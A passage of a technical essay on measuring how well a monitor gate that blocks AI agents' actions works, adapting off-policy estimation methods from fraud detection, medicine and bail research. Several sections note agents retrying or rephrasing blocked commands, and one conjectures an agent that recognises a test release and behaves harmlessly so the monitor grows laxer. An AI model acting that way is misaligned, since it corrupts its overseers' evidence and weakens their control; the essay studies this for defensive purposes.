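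The same weighting would correct the estimated harm rate for credential searches. The gate blocked 1,900 of them, 495 harmful. If the operator releases 5%, about 95 run and about 25 do harm. Giving each released search a weight of 20 yields an estimate of roughly 495 harms in 1,900 searches. Adding the 5 harms among the 100 allowed searches gives roughly 500 in 2,000, the true rate of 25%. The releases cause about 25 harms a round, compared with the 495 extra harms that followed when the operator retrained on the bare log.

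Stripe later replaced the flat 5% with a release probability that falls as the score rises. A charge that scores 100 is almost certainly fraud, so releasing it costs money and provides little new information, whereas a charge that scores 51 could easily be legitimate. In Manapat's example, a charge that scores 55 has a 30% chance of release and one that scores 65 has a 20% chance, while at 100 the chance may be one in 1,000 or 10,000. Manapat suggests that the risk team set a budget for the fraud it lets through, such as $10,000 a month, and use most of it on the charges whose classification is least certain.

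Manapat credits the idea to work on advertising by researchers at Microsoft and Facebook. That work was probably *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012), which shows how to predict the effects of changes to the system that places ads on Bing.

It is unclear how much of this Stripe still does. Stripe's *How we built it*, an engineer's account of its fraud product, says that about 1 in 1,000 payments is fraudulent and that Stripe wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments, but it doesn't mention releasing blocked payments at random. To get the second figure, Stripe must have estimated how many blocked payments were legitimate. ByteByteGo's *How Stripe Detects Fraudulent Transactions Within 100 ms* attributes such estimates to proprietary techniques, which it doesn't describe.

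Other payment companies have at least designed similar systems. *Software and methods for risk and fraud mitigation* (Li, Brocoum and Bayer, 2014), a Visa patent, describes a random control group of transactions that skip the active fraud rules. If too few of the transactions a rule would have declined turn out to be fraudulent, the system switches the rule off. It can also keep known fraudulent cards and addresses out of the control group. *Automatic Control Group Generation* (Sharma and Rouhsedaghat, 2026), a PayPal patent application, describes a system that automatically approves a control group of transactions. Sharma and Rouhsedaghat acknowledge that this loses money, and take dollar amounts into account when choosing transactions to limit the loss. Patents don't prove that anyone uses the method today. *Virtual Control Group* (Tocker, 2022), written at Meta, reports that product or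 regulatory constraints often rule out control groups.

### Why the weights work

Call yᵢ 1 if blocked action i would do harm and 0 if it wouldn't. Let pᵢ be its propensity, and let Rᵢ be 1 if the random draw releases it and 0 otherwise. Inverse weighting estimates the number of harmful actions among the blocked ones as

estimate = Σ Rᵢ yᵢ / pᵢ

The operator can compute this sum because yᵢ matters only where Rᵢ is 1, and the operator has seen the outcomes of those actions. Over many repetitions of the draw, Rᵢ averages pᵢ, so each term averages yᵢ and the sum averages the true number of harmful actions. This holds however the operator chose the propensities, as long as every harmful action had one above zero. The estimate also needs no model of which actions are dangerous. This is a major advantage over methods for estimating outcomes where the propensity is zero, which have to assume something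 about the actions nobody released.

The operator can use the same log to test gates it has never deployed. In one of Manapat's examples, four allowed charges remain in the log. A legitimate charge that scored 10 and a fraudulent one that scored 45 each have weight 1. The other two are released charges, a legitimate one that scored between 50 and 62 and has weight 4, and a fraudulent one that scored 65 and has weight 5. Blocking charges that score above 50 has an estimated precision of 5/9, or 0.56, and an estimated recall of 5/6, or 0.83. Blocking only those above 62 would raise the estimated precision to 1 and leave recall unchanged.

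*Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a Microsoft system that uses the same principle to choose news stories and other content. The error of the weighted estimates grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies under test. Testing a billion policies takes about as much data as 21 ordinary A/B tests, in which each policy runs on its own share of the traffic. The error also grows as the smallest propensity shrinks, and if a choice has zero propensity, the method can't evaluate policies that would make it.

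### What to log, and when

For every charge, Stripe's system logs an identifier, the score, the propensity, the decision the model would have made and the decision the system took, then adds the outcome later. Agarwal and colleagues insist that a system record the propensity and the exact input at the moment of decision, because they have seen many ways that reconstructing them later can fail.

Sometimes the log stores a reference to a database entry instead of the value the model saw, and another process changes the entry before training. Sometimes a later stage overrides the algorithm's choice. On Microsoft's MSN news site, editors could lock a story in place, and a typical log would record the locked story with the probability of the story the algorithm had picked. Engineers have also accidentally included the probability in the model's input features.

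A gate for AI agents could have all of these problems. If a user approves an action that auto mode blocked and the log records only "allowed", an analyst may mistake it for a random release and give it a weight of 20. The operator should therefore log the monitor's verdict, the random draw and any human override separately. Recomputing the propensity later is unreliable if the monitor has changed versions or gives different scores to the same input. If an action had a 5% chance of release but the log records 50%, the estimate will count it as 2 actions instead of 20.

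Delay causes a similar error. If a released action leaks an access key, the action looks harmless until someone uses the key, which may take weeks. Microsoft's system waits a fixed time before passing any outcome to training, so that fast outcomes aren't overrepresented. It waits ten minutes for clicks on MSN, while Stripe allows about 60 days for disputes, according to its talk. Nobody knows of a natural waiting time for the damage an agent can do.

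The draws must also be independent. A fraudster may try the same card ten times in a row, so Manapat recommends making one draw for the whole payment session, then allowing or blocking everything in it. Agents retry too, as the tests of LEANGUARD showed. If every attempt has its own 5% chance, an agent that tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting through at least once. One draw per session would keep the chance at 5% however many times the agent retried within it, and Microsoft's method of deriving the random number from the event's identifier would make this easy to implement. But an agent's session may contain hours of commands, compared with a few payments in a checkout session, and if the draw allowed the session, all the dangerous commands in it would run.

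### The price of an estimate

Suppose K of the blocked actions are harmful and the operator releases each blocked action independently with probability p. Each harmful action contributes 1/p to the estimate with probability p, and otherwise nothing. The variance of that contribution is (1 − p)/p, so the estimate has a standard error of

√( K(1 − p)/p )

Dividing by K gives the relative standard error:

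√( (1 − p)/(pK) )

When p is small, 1 − p is close to 1. Since pK is the expected number of harms released, the relative error is roughly one divided by the square root of that number. The harmless releases hardly help. For the running example, where K is 900, the formula gives:

| Share released | Actions released | Expected harms | Estimate and standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,000 | 450 | 900 ± 30 |
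| 10% | 400 | 90 | 900 ± 90 |
| 5% | 200 | 45 | 900 ± 131 |
| 1% | 40 | 9 | 900 ± 298 |
| 0.1% | 4 | 0.9 | 900 ± 948 |

In the last row, the chance that no harmful action is released is 0.999 to the power 900, or about 41%. In that case the estimate is zero, and the operator would conclude that the gate had never blocked anything dangerous. If one harmful action is released, the estimate is 1,000.

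At a release probability of 5%, the operator can estimate precision and recall fairly accurately. The standard error of 131 on the number of harms corresponds to about 3 percentage points of precision. Recall is even more certain, because it equals the estimated number of harms divided by the sum of that estimate and the 100 known misses. An estimate one standard error too low gives a recall of 88.5%, and one that is one standard error too high gives 91.2%. The operator can reduce the standard error to about 115 by multiplying the harmful share of the released actions by 4,000, the known number of blocks.

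More traffic doesn't reduce the number of harms the operator must allow. With ten million actions, the gate would block 9,000 harmful ones, and the operator could get the same relative error by releasing 0.5% of blocked actions instead of 5%, but that would still allow 45 harms. This helps a payment company, since 45 frauds matter less as it grows, but if each harm is a disaster, making up a smaller share of the total doesn't make the 45 more acceptable.

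Releasing whole sessions rather than individual actions raises the standard error. Suppose the 900 harmful actions come from 90 sessions with 10 in each. Releasing 5% of sessions still allows 45 harmful actions on average, but the standard error rises from 131 to 414 because the operator is sampling from 90 sessions instead of 900 separate actions.

Uneven propensities can cause the same problem. A charge with a score of 100 and a one-in-10,000 chance of release carries a weight of 10,000. When Stripe tracked its precision and recall over a rolling 90-day window, both figures jumped whenever such a charge entered or left the window.

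### Spending the budget

If every harm causes the same loss, a flat release rate is better than Stripe's falling curve for estimating how many harms the gate prevents. Suppose a kind of action does harm with probability h, and each harm causes a loss of c. Releasing such an action with probability p adds about h/p to the variance of the estimate and h·p·c to the expected loss. To get the smallest variance for a given expected loss, the operator should make p proportional to 1/√c, which doesn't depend on h. The falling curve makes sense for Stripe's other purpose, deciding whether to move the threshold from 50 to 62, because that decision depends on charges near the threshold.

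The slope reverses if the operator must limit the number of releases rather than the harm they cause, for example because an engineer has to watch each one. The best p is then proportional to √h, so the riskiest actions should run most often. Insurers face a similar limit, since investigating a suspicious claim takes staff time but doesn't cause fraud. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that insurers who investigate only the most suspicious claims can learn the wrong signs of fraud, and recommends choosing claims at random with probabilities proportional to their predicted risk.

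The square root also appears in Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, a study of how a company such as Spotify should randomise its recommendations to evaluate a new recommender before launching it. If the company knows nothing about the new recommender or its users' tastes, the safest choice is to pick items at random with equal probabilities. If it knows both, the best probability for each item is proportional to the probability that the new recommender would pick it, multiplied by the square root of the chance that the user will play it. In one simulation with 10,000 items, 1,000 observations from a well-chosen design gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 from uniform randomisation.

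For recommendations, the informative items are also the ones people like, and Douglas and colleagues prove that their best design pleases users at least as much as the recommender under test. A gate has the opposite problem, because the outcome to be counted is harm. They also show that when the policy under test always makes the same choice in a given situation, the best way to evaluate it is to run it. "Allow everything" is such a policy, so if an operator wants to know what the agent would do without a gate and gives no weight to harm, the best design is to turn the gate off.

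Another of their results concerns very small propensities. Releasing one kind of action is sure to improve the overall estimate if p is above

1 / ( h × (n + 1) )

where n is the expected number of actions of that kind. For the 1,900 blocked credential searches, h is 26% and the threshold is about 0.2%, the point at which the operator should expect to release one harmful search. Below it, the estimate may be more accurate if the operator never releases such searches and counts them all as harmless, since a rare outcome with an enormous weight can do more damage than a steady error. Douglas and colleagues add that a design of this sort achieves its small error by giving up on learning anything. An operator can't escape the dilemma by making the release probability tiny.

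They also find that basing the probabilities on a model's noisy predictions increases the error, and they recommend pulling the predictions towards their average first. For a gate, this means not relying too heavily on the monitor's scores when choosing which actions to release. If the monitor gives a harmful action a very low score, a rule based on √h will rarely release it, and if the action does run, its weight will be huge.

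Learning theorists study how often to probe under the name "apple tasting", after a problem that Helmbold and colleagues analysed in 2000. A sorter must decide whether to taste or discard each apple, and never finds out whether a discarded apple was rotten. *Apple Tasting* (2023) gives spam filters as a modern example. *The Price of Partial Information with Switching Costs* (2026) analyses a learner that probes at rate κ over T decisions. Its regret, meaning its extra loss compared with always making the better of the two choices, is of order

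1/κ + κT

The κT term is the regret from probing, and the 1/κ term is the regret from noticing too late that the other choice has become better. Their sum is smallest when κ is about 1/√T. Over a million decisions, that means probing about one time in 1,000, for a total regret on the order of 1,000. The proof requires that each missed chance to switch adds at most one unit of regret.

### Holdout sets

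Medical risk scores need the same kind of evidence, with patients in place of released actions. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2023) develops a brief proposal by Liley and colleagues. Its main example is a score that estimates a pregnant woman's risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure, so that doctors can prescribe aspirin to those who need it. Aspirin lowers the risk, so retraining the score on all patients would make high-risk patients look safe.

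In each period, the hospital therefore chooses some patients at random and doesn't calculate a score for them. Their doctors follow the best practice available without a score. At the end of the period, the hospital trains the next score on these patients alone and uses it for everyone outside the next holdout set. It can't instead train on scored patients who went untreated, because their doctors had reasons for not treating them.

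If n of N patients are in the holdout set, the total cost is

k₁n + k₂(n) × (N − n)

Here k₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost for a patient whose score comes from a model trained on n cases. A larger holdout set increases the first term but improves the score.

The main theorem assumes that the true risks and the patient population drift gradually but by a non-negligible amount, and that patients arrive independently at a steady rate of N per unit of time. It also assumes that prediction error falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the amount of training data, and that the loss from using a score is proportional to its squared error. The hospital then does best with a holdout set of order N^(1/3) for each update and about N^(1/3) updates per unit of time. The total loss grows as N^(2/3), so the loss per patient shrinks as N grows. Keeping the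 old score, retraining on everybody, or using any other method that leaves a lasting error causes a loss proportional to N.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that no alternative is as good in general, because the records of treated patients don't determine what would have happened without the score. They allow that detailed treatment records might help, but doctors' decisions are too subtle for anyone to say how much the score influenced them. An automatic gate is different because its log can show exactly which actions the monitor stopped. But the log has no outcomes for those actions, so the researchers' conclusion still holds.

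For single actions, a holdout set is equivalent to releasing blocked actions at a flat rate. Switching the gate off for a random 5% of actions lets 5% of the blocked ones run and doesn't affect those it would have allowed. If every constant in the theory is set to one, a million actions require holding out 10,000, of which the gate would have blocked about 40, including 9 harmful ones. A billion actions require holding out a million, including about 900 harmful ones. The held-out share falls from 1% to 0.1%, but the number of harmful actions released rises a hundredfold.

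This counts as a success in the theory because costs are summed, and each held-out case adds no more than k₁ on average. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues call the assumption that k₁ is finite "important" and "subtle". If leaving even one case unscored is unacceptable, k₁ is infinite, and so is the total cost for any n above zero. They write that people must then make do with a score that is far from the best.

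### When one release could be a catastrophe

Suppose that 9 of the 900 harmful actions the gate blocks would be catastrophes. Releasing 5% of blocked actions then has a 37% chance of causing at least one catastrophe. In the other 63% of cases, the operator estimates that there are zero catastrophes among the blocked actions and learns almost nothing about the catastrophic ones.

Repetition makes this worse. If every release carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe, the chance of getting through 1,000 releases without one is only 37%. In ordinary learning problems losses add up, so a learner can make up for a bad start. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, instead multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round. They prove that, in general, an algorithm must either consult a mentor constantly or be nearly certain to cause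 a catastrophe. When the mentor's behaviour is learnable by standard methods, the share of rounds that need a query falls towards zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) explains that the learner needn't try the dangerous action itself, because the mentor shows it what to do. A gate trained this way would use the mentor's verdicts as labels instead of the outcomes of released actions.

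Many exploration methods are optimistic, meaning they try options they know little about in case these turn out well. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, objects that optimism relies on later gains to make up for early mistakes. In the running example, releasing 45 harmful actions raises the harms in that round from 100 to 145. If the improved monitor then misses 5 fewer harms in every later round, it takes nine rounds to make up for the extra 45. But a catastrophe may prevent any later rounds or leave nobody willing to run them.

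There is also a serious case for releasing some blocked actions. A gate that can't learn also lets catastrophes through, and without fresh data a monitor may let through more each year. If only catastrophes count, the harm assigned to each one appears in both terms of the holdout formula and cancels out, so the operator's aim is to minimise their number. Some releases could then be justified even if each catastrophe were a million times worse than an ordinary harm. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues make a similar ethical argument for medicine, that refusing to hold anyone out can leave all patients worse off.

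That argument is valid, but it depends on releases preventing more harm than they cause, which seems unlikely for catastrophes. Suppose that in every million actions the gate misses 1 catastrophe and blocks 9. Releasing 5% of blocked actions adds 0.45 expected catastrophes. To offset that within a round, the releases would have to cut the miss rate for catastrophes almost in half, on the evidence of one released catastrophe or, more often, none. The improvement could last for many rounds, but agents and tasks change, so the operator would have to keep releasing actions to keep the monitor up to date. Someone who holds that causing a catastrophe on purpose is worse than failing to prevent one will reject the trade even if it would reduce the expected number of catastrophes.

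### Releasing only what can be undone

The most promising reply is to keep releasing some blocked actions but exclude any that could be catastrophic. The operator might release changes to files under version control, where anyone can restore the earlier version, but never release a payment or a message to an outsider. The payment patents contain milder versions of this idea in Visa's list of known fraudulent cards and PayPal's use of dollar amounts. Excluding catastrophic actions is also consistent with the 1/√c rule, under which the probability of release goes to zero as the harm grows without limit.

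Suppose a gate blocks 4,000 actions and lets 100 harmful ones through. Of the blocked actions, 3,600 are reversible, including 880 harmful ones, and 400 are irreversible, including 20 harmful ones. Releasing 5% of the reversible actions gives an estimate of 880 ± 129 harmful ones. None of the irreversible actions are released, so as far as the evaluator can tell, anywhere from 0 to 400 of them are harmful. Ignoring sampling error, this puts the gate's overall recall between 90% and 93%. That range is narrow, but the releases measure the gate well only on reversible actions, where mistakes matter least. If 2 of the 100 harmful actions that got through were irreversible, recall on irreversible actions could be anywhere from 0 to 99.5%.

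The operator also can't assume that the monitor is equally accurate on reversible and irreversible actions. Deleting a file in a version-controlled folder and deleting the only backup may look alike as commands, and the test needs to measure whether the monitor can tell them apart. The operator also has to decide which actions are reversible before releasing them, and some of those decisions will be wrong. A simple rule would classify opening a file of credentials as reversible because it changes nothing, but an agent that has read a password can still use it after the file is restored. The rule would have to account for everything the agent might do next, which is much of what the monitor was already trying to predict.

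### Releasing in front of a second safeguard

Another option is to release an action only when a second safeguard can still prevent the worst outcome. A mail server might hold outgoing messages for an hour, or a network filter might stop private data from leaving the company. Running the action in a sandbox is more thorough, but it changes the action's environment. If the second safeguard fails 1 time in 100, independently each time, the 37% chance of a catastrophe falls to about 0.45%.

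The operator still needs evidence for the 1 in 100 figure. It can measure how often the filter stops ordinary mistakes, but it has as little data on the filter's performance against catastrophic actions as on the monitor's. When the filter works, it also hides the outcome, one step later than the gate did. The operator learns that the agent opened the credentials and then tried to send them out, which is much more than the gate's log contained, but not whether anyone would have misused them. A monitor trained on that record may come to treat attempted leaks as safe, when they are safe only while the filter stays in place.

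### An agent that notices its release

Unlike a card payment, an agent may react to having its action released. Of the 2,000 credential searches, the gate normally allows 100, and releasing 5% of the rest adds about 95. When a search succeeds, there is a 49% chance that it was a release. An agent that has learned how often such searches fail could roughly estimate that chance, and if the gate otherwise always blocks a kind of action, the agent would know that any success was a release.

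An agent's belief that it is being watched can change the outcome of a release only when the harm depends on what the agent does next. A deleted database is gone whatever the agent believes. But an agent that wanted the monitor to become less strict could open the credentials, infer that somebody was watching, and do nothing further with them. The log would then record a harmless outcome. This breaks the consistency assumption, because the outcome of a release would no longer be the outcome of an ordinary allowed action. Inverse weighting would make the error worse by counting each of these harmless outcomes 20 times, and the next monitor would learn that searches for credentials are safe.

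That is a conjecture about how an agent might behave, and a less capable or less devious agent would give undistorted data. The operator can make releases harder to spot by returning exactly the response that an allowed action gets, with the same timing, and by concentrating releases near the threshold, where the gate often allows ordinary actions of the same kind. Neither measure helps with the actions the monitor scores highest, because the gate almost never allows those and an agent can therefore tell from the release itself that it is a test.

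## Estimating what blocked actions would have done without releasing any

A gate with a fixed threshold blocks every action that scores above it, so an operator who won't release any has no outcomes from blocked actions to weight. Statisticians can still estimate the missing outcomes, but all their methods start from the actions the gate allowed and add an assumption about how the blocked ones differ.

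### Predicting harm from the allowed actions

The most direct method is an outcome model. The operator trains a model on the allowed actions to predict m(X), the probability that an action with description X does harm. The operator then applies it to the blocked actions and adds up the predictions to estimate how many actions the gate blocked that would have done harm.

Suppose that in the running example the monitor's scores run from 0 to 99, the gate blocks every action scoring 50 or more, and 800 of the 4,000 blocked actions fall in each band of ten points. Among the allowed actions, 1% of those scoring in the 30s and 2% of those scoring in the 40s did harm. One analyst extends this trend in a straight line, from 3% in the 50s to 7% in the 90s, and predicts that 200 of the blocked actions would have done harm. Another assumes that the risk doubles every ten points, reaching 64% in the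 90s, and predicts 992. Both curves fit the rates in the 30s and 40s exactly, but the straight line implies a recall of 67% and the doubling curve 91%.

The doubling curve comes close to the true figures of 900 and 90%, but the operator has no evidence in the log for preferring it. A model that uses other inputs besides the score has the same problem. The credential searches that ran did harm 5% of the time, so a model trained on them predicts 95 harms among the 1,900 blocked searches, when the true number is 495. The method is even weaker for catastrophes. If none of the 100 harms that got through was a catastrophe, the training data contain no examples of one, and the model will probably predict a risk near zero for every action.

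### A correction that needs executed actions

Statisticians often combine an outcome model with inverse weighting in what they call a doubly robust estimator. For the number of harms that would occur if every action ran, it is

estimate = Σ [ m(Xᵢ) + (Rᵢ / pᵢ) × (yᵢ − m(Xᵢ)) ]

where Rᵢ is now 1 if action i ran for any reason, pᵢ is its propensity and yᵢ is 1 if it does harm when it runs. The formula begins with the model's prediction for every action. Wherever an action ran, it then adds the model's error, weighted up to represent similar actions that didn't run. If the model is right, these errors average zero, even if the propensities are wrong. If the propensities are right, the errors cancel the model's mistakes on average. The estimate is therefore sound if either ingredient is.

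The model predicts 95 harms among the blocked credential searches. In the 5% release described earlier, it predicts that 5 of the 95 released searches will do harm, but about 25 do. Multiplying the surplus of 20 by the weight of 20 adds 400 to the estimate, bringing it to the correct total of 495.

Without releases, Rᵢ and pᵢ are both zero for every blocked action. Their ratio is undefined, and in practice the analyst leaves the term out. For the allowed actions pᵢ is 1, so the prediction cancels and only the real outcome remains. The estimate becomes

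harms among allowed actions + Σ m(Xᵢ) over blocked actions

which is just the outcome model's answer. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, split the formula in this way for recommendation and search systems, where "deficient support" means that the old system never took some of the actions a new one might take. On those actions, the doubly robust estimator has only one source of protection, and it is the one the operator can't check.

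They also prove that inverse weighting alone gives an estimate that is too low by exactly the average reward the new system would earn from the unsupported actions. An operator who used it to estimate the harm with the gate off would get 100, when the true figure is 1,000. The gap of 900 is a bias, so more traffic would not remove it.

Inverse weighting gives every unsupported action a value of zero, so it treats all blocked actions as harmless if the analyst codes harm as 1, and as harmful if the analyst codes a safe outcome as 1. In one experiment, Sachdeva and colleagues shifted the rewards from a 0 to 1 scale to a −1 to 0 scale, and the systems trained this way became much worse, although the shift did not change which choices were good. Zero is the best possible reward on the second scale, so even with unlimited data, a learner may choose a policy worth −0.7 over one worth −0.1 if at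 least 60% of the worse policy's choices are ones the old system never made.

*Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) studies websites that always show a given user the same ranked list. Users still click on the items with some probability, and weights based on those click probabilities can replace the missing propensities. This method requires users to respond to items the site displays, so it doesn't carry over to blocked actions, which produce no such response.

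### Actions near the threshold

If a gate blocks actions that score 50 or more, an action that scores 50 probably resembles one that scores 49, which the gate allows. Economists call comparisons across such a cut-off regression discontinuity designs. In *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies*, Narita, Okumura and colleagues (2023) turn the idea into an estimator for systems that are partly or entirely deterministic. They replace the propensity with the average probability of a decision over a small neighbourhood of similar cases, as the neighbourhood shrinks. For a gate, the average probability of allowing an action is 1 well below the threshold, 0 well above it, and about one half at the threshold. The estimator can then treat cases near the threshold almost as if a coin toss had decided them, provided that the average outcome doesn't jump there for some other reason.

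Narita and colleagues applied the method to Mercari, an online marketplace that used a fixed rule to decide which customers got a coupon. They estimated that offering it to more customers would bring in more revenue than the coupons cost. To extend the result beyond the boundary, they assumed that a coupon raises spending by the same amount, on average, for every kind of customer.

This assumption can't hold for a gate, though it might be tolerable for coupons. A blocked action does no harm, so the difference between allowing and blocking an action is its probability of harm. If that difference were the same for all actions, they would all be equally dangerous and a monitor would be useless. Without the assumption, as Narita and colleagues explain, the estimate describes only the cases on the boundary. An operator could use it to judge the effect of moving the threshold from 50 to 51, but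 not the danger of an action that scores 95.

Even near the threshold, agents cause problems that customers don't. Apollo Research's gate rates severity in whole numbers, so the actions closest to a 6 are the 5s, which may be quite different. A blocked agent may also rephrase its command until it gets through. The actions that score 49 would then include disguised versions of actions that first scored 60, and the harm rate just below the threshold would be a poor guide to the rate just above it.

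### Reviewers and gates of different strictness

Human decision-makers differ in how much they let through, and this variation can provide evidence about cases beyond those near the decision boundary. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) used it to compare judges with an algorithm, using records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City. A judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and only those who go home can miss their court date. Which judge hears a case depends largely on who is working that day, so lenient and strict judges in the same courthouse see similar defendants.

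The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues simulated jailing more of that group's defendants, starting with those the algorithm rated riskiest, until the jailing rate matched that of a stricter group of judges. They knew what these defendants had done after release, so they could count how many missed court dates the extra jailing would have prevented. The second most lenient fifth of judges jailed 6.6 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient fifth and had 9.9% fewer missed court dates. Following the algorithm's ranking could have achieved the same reduction by jailing only 2.8 percentage points more.

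*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) developed this method and called it contraction. It assumes that judges have comparable caseloads, and that lenient judges are no better than strict ones at spotting risks that the records don't show. Kleinberg and colleagues tested the second assumption by training a model on the defendants whom lenient judges released. The model predicted the behaviour of defendants released by stricter judges about as well as it did for those released by lenient judges, which gives the assumption some support. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls contraction a heuristic, and instead treats the assignment of judges as an instrument, meaning something that affects the outcome only by changing the decision.

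For a gate, the equivalent of a lenient judge could be an older version with a higher threshold. Suppose the operator once divided sessions at random between a version that blocks at 50 and above and one that blocks at 70 and above, and each version checked a million actions. The strict version blocked 4,000 and let 100 harms through. The lenient one blocked 2,400 and let 260 harms through. The 1,600 actions between the thresholds therefore included about 160 harmful ones. The outcome model's straight line predicted 56 harms there and the doubling curve predicted 96, so both analysts were wrong, and the second one's total was nearly correct only by luck.

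Comparing these two versions can also show which gate is better, even if nobody knows how many actions were harmful. The strict version stopped 160 more harms, but it blocked 1,600 more actions, so it also raised 1,440 more false alarms. It is the better choice if one harm is worse than nine false alarms. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that a randomised comparison reveals the difference in error between two live decision systems, although it doesn't reveal the error of either. In the paper's trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, judges saw a computed risk score in a random half of about 1,900 bail hearings, and their error rate was the same with it as without it.

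Such comparisons require that the version in use affects outcomes only through its decisions. In the trial, defendants didn't know whether the judge had the score, but an agent that meets fewer blocks may go on to attempt different things. After the two versions first disagree in a session, the actions they review are no longer alike. The lenient version also let 160 extra harms happen, which differs from a release only in that the operator didn't do it in order to learn.

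In the bail study, judges differed even over the defendants with the highest risk scores. They released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear. The judges weren't using the algorithm, and they often disagreed with it. When a gate acts on its own monitor's score, there is no such disagreement to learn from. Every version that an operator would be willing to run blocks an action scoring 95, so no version provides outcomes for the actions that matter most. A new monitor built on different principles would give some of its highest scores to actions that the old gate allowed, and the operator could check what those actions did. There would still be no outcomes for the actions that both monitors score as most dangerous.

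### From the widest range to a narrower one

Another approach is to work out the range of possible values instead of a single estimate, which economists call partial identification. In the running example, recall is H / (H + 100), where H is the number of harmful blocked actions, so without further assumptions it can be anywhere from 0% to 97.6%. Only further assumptions, not more data, can narrow this range. The operator can add them one at a time to see how much each one narrows it.

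| Assumption | Harmful among the 4,000 blocked | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 4,000 | 0% to 97.6% |
| Risk never falls as the score rises | 80 to 4,000 | 44% to 97.6% |
| The strict and lenient versions saw comparable actions | 160 to 2,560 | 62% to 96.2% |
| Both of these | 400 to 2,560 | 80% to 96.2% |
| Risk doubles every ten points | 992 | 91% |

The second row uses the 2% harm rate of allowed actions in the 40s as a minimum for everything above them. The third row's minimum is the 160 harms that the strict version is known to have stopped, and its maximum adds all 2,400 actions that even the lenient version blocked. The fourth row combines the two assumptions, so if 10% of the actions between 50 and 69 are harmful, at least 10% of those from 70 up must be as well. The last row gives a single estimate instead of a range, but only by assuming an exact curve.

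D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains why two live systems give a tighter range than one. For each kind of outcome, the analyst can use the system that reveals more of it. He compares a permissive lender, whose records contain more defaults, with a cautious one, whose records may contain more borrowers who repay. In the gate example, the lenient version reveals more of both harmful and harmless actions, so the analyst uses it for both limits.

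The assumption that risk never falls as the score rises is about the monitor, which is the thing being tested. It could be false if an agent has learned to phrase harmless requests alarmingly, or if the monitor gives a high score to any action containing the word "delete". De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest a different assumption, based on agreement among experts. If several decision-makers would all reject a case, the analyst treats its bad outcome as known. If five independent reviewers would have blocked the same 500 actions, this assumption would raise the minimum number of harms to 500 and the minimum recall to 83%. But reviewers can all make the same mistake, and language models trained on much the same text are not very independent reviewers.

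### When the reviewer knew more than the log

Human reviewers often act on information missing from the log, such as something from an engineer's lunchtime conversation. Their decisions therefore bias an outcome model trained on the actions they allowed.

Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, let the analyst state how bad this problem might be. For cases with the same recorded description x, they define

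δ(x) = risk among rejected cases − risk among accepted cases

If δ is zero everywhere, outcomes are missing at random and the outcome model is correct. If δ can take any possible value, the result is the worst-case range. The analyst chooses limits on δ between these extremes, and the method converts them into bounds on recall, precision and other measures. The analyst can limit the ratio of the two risks or derive the limits from an instrument, such as the random assignment of reviewers.

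An analyst can set a seemingly generous limit on how much riskier rejected actions are than allowed ones, and the limit may still be far too low. The engineer from the first section reviewed 1,000 actions with identical log entries. She rejected 99, of which 9 were harmful, and one of the 901 she allowed did harm. If an analyst assumed that rejected actions were up to ten times as risky as allowed ones, he would conclude that she stopped at most 1.1 harmful actions, a recall of at most 52%. Her true recall is 90%, and to include that figure he would have had to allow a ratio of 82. The ratio has to be larger for reviewers who make better use of information missing from the log, so modest limits are least accurate for the best reviewers.

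Rambachan and colleagues also consider a proxy, a second outcome that is observed for every case. For example, a bank may know whether a rejected applicant defaulted on another lender's credit card. They assume that the proxy agrees with the true outcome as often among rejected cases as among accepted ones with the same description. For a gate, the obvious proxy is somebody's later verdict on the action, but the assumption can then be badly wrong. A judge who calls everything harmless would agree with the real outcome in 99.99% of allowed actions. If the description x is too coarse to separate dangerous actions from safe ones, an analyst who applied that figure to the blocked actions would conclude that almost none of them were harmful.

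The most useful idea in the paper for a safety decision may be the breakdown level, which is how large the hidden difference would have to be to overturn a conclusion. The analyst can report this instead of defending one limit on δ. In data from an Australian bank, ignoring hidden differences made a credit score look more accurate for applicants with higher incomes, and Rambachan and colleagues calculate how large those differences must be before that gap could vanish. An operator could do something similar for a claim that recall is at least 80%. That claim requires 400 harmful actions among the 4,000 blocked, a rate of 10%, which is five times the rate in the 40s. People who know the system can argue about whether the blocked actions are five times as risky more easily than they can argue about recall directly.

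Strictly, their estimators require every kind of case to have some minimum chance of acceptance, so they suit a gate with human reviewers better than one with a fixed threshold. The same is true of the work by Liu, Molinari and Velez, who ask whether another rule would do better than the current one when decisions may rest on unrecorded information. They focus on rules that make fewer errors for two groups of people without treating the groups less equally. They show that the analyst can test a replacement by assuming that the current rule was right about every case whose outcome is missing, since this assumption is the least favorable to any replacement. If the replacement still makes fewer errors for both groups, it would do so however the missing outcomes turned out. The proof excludes any kind of case for which the data don't include both good and bad outcomes, and an automatic gate produces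 many of those.

### A wide range or a precise number

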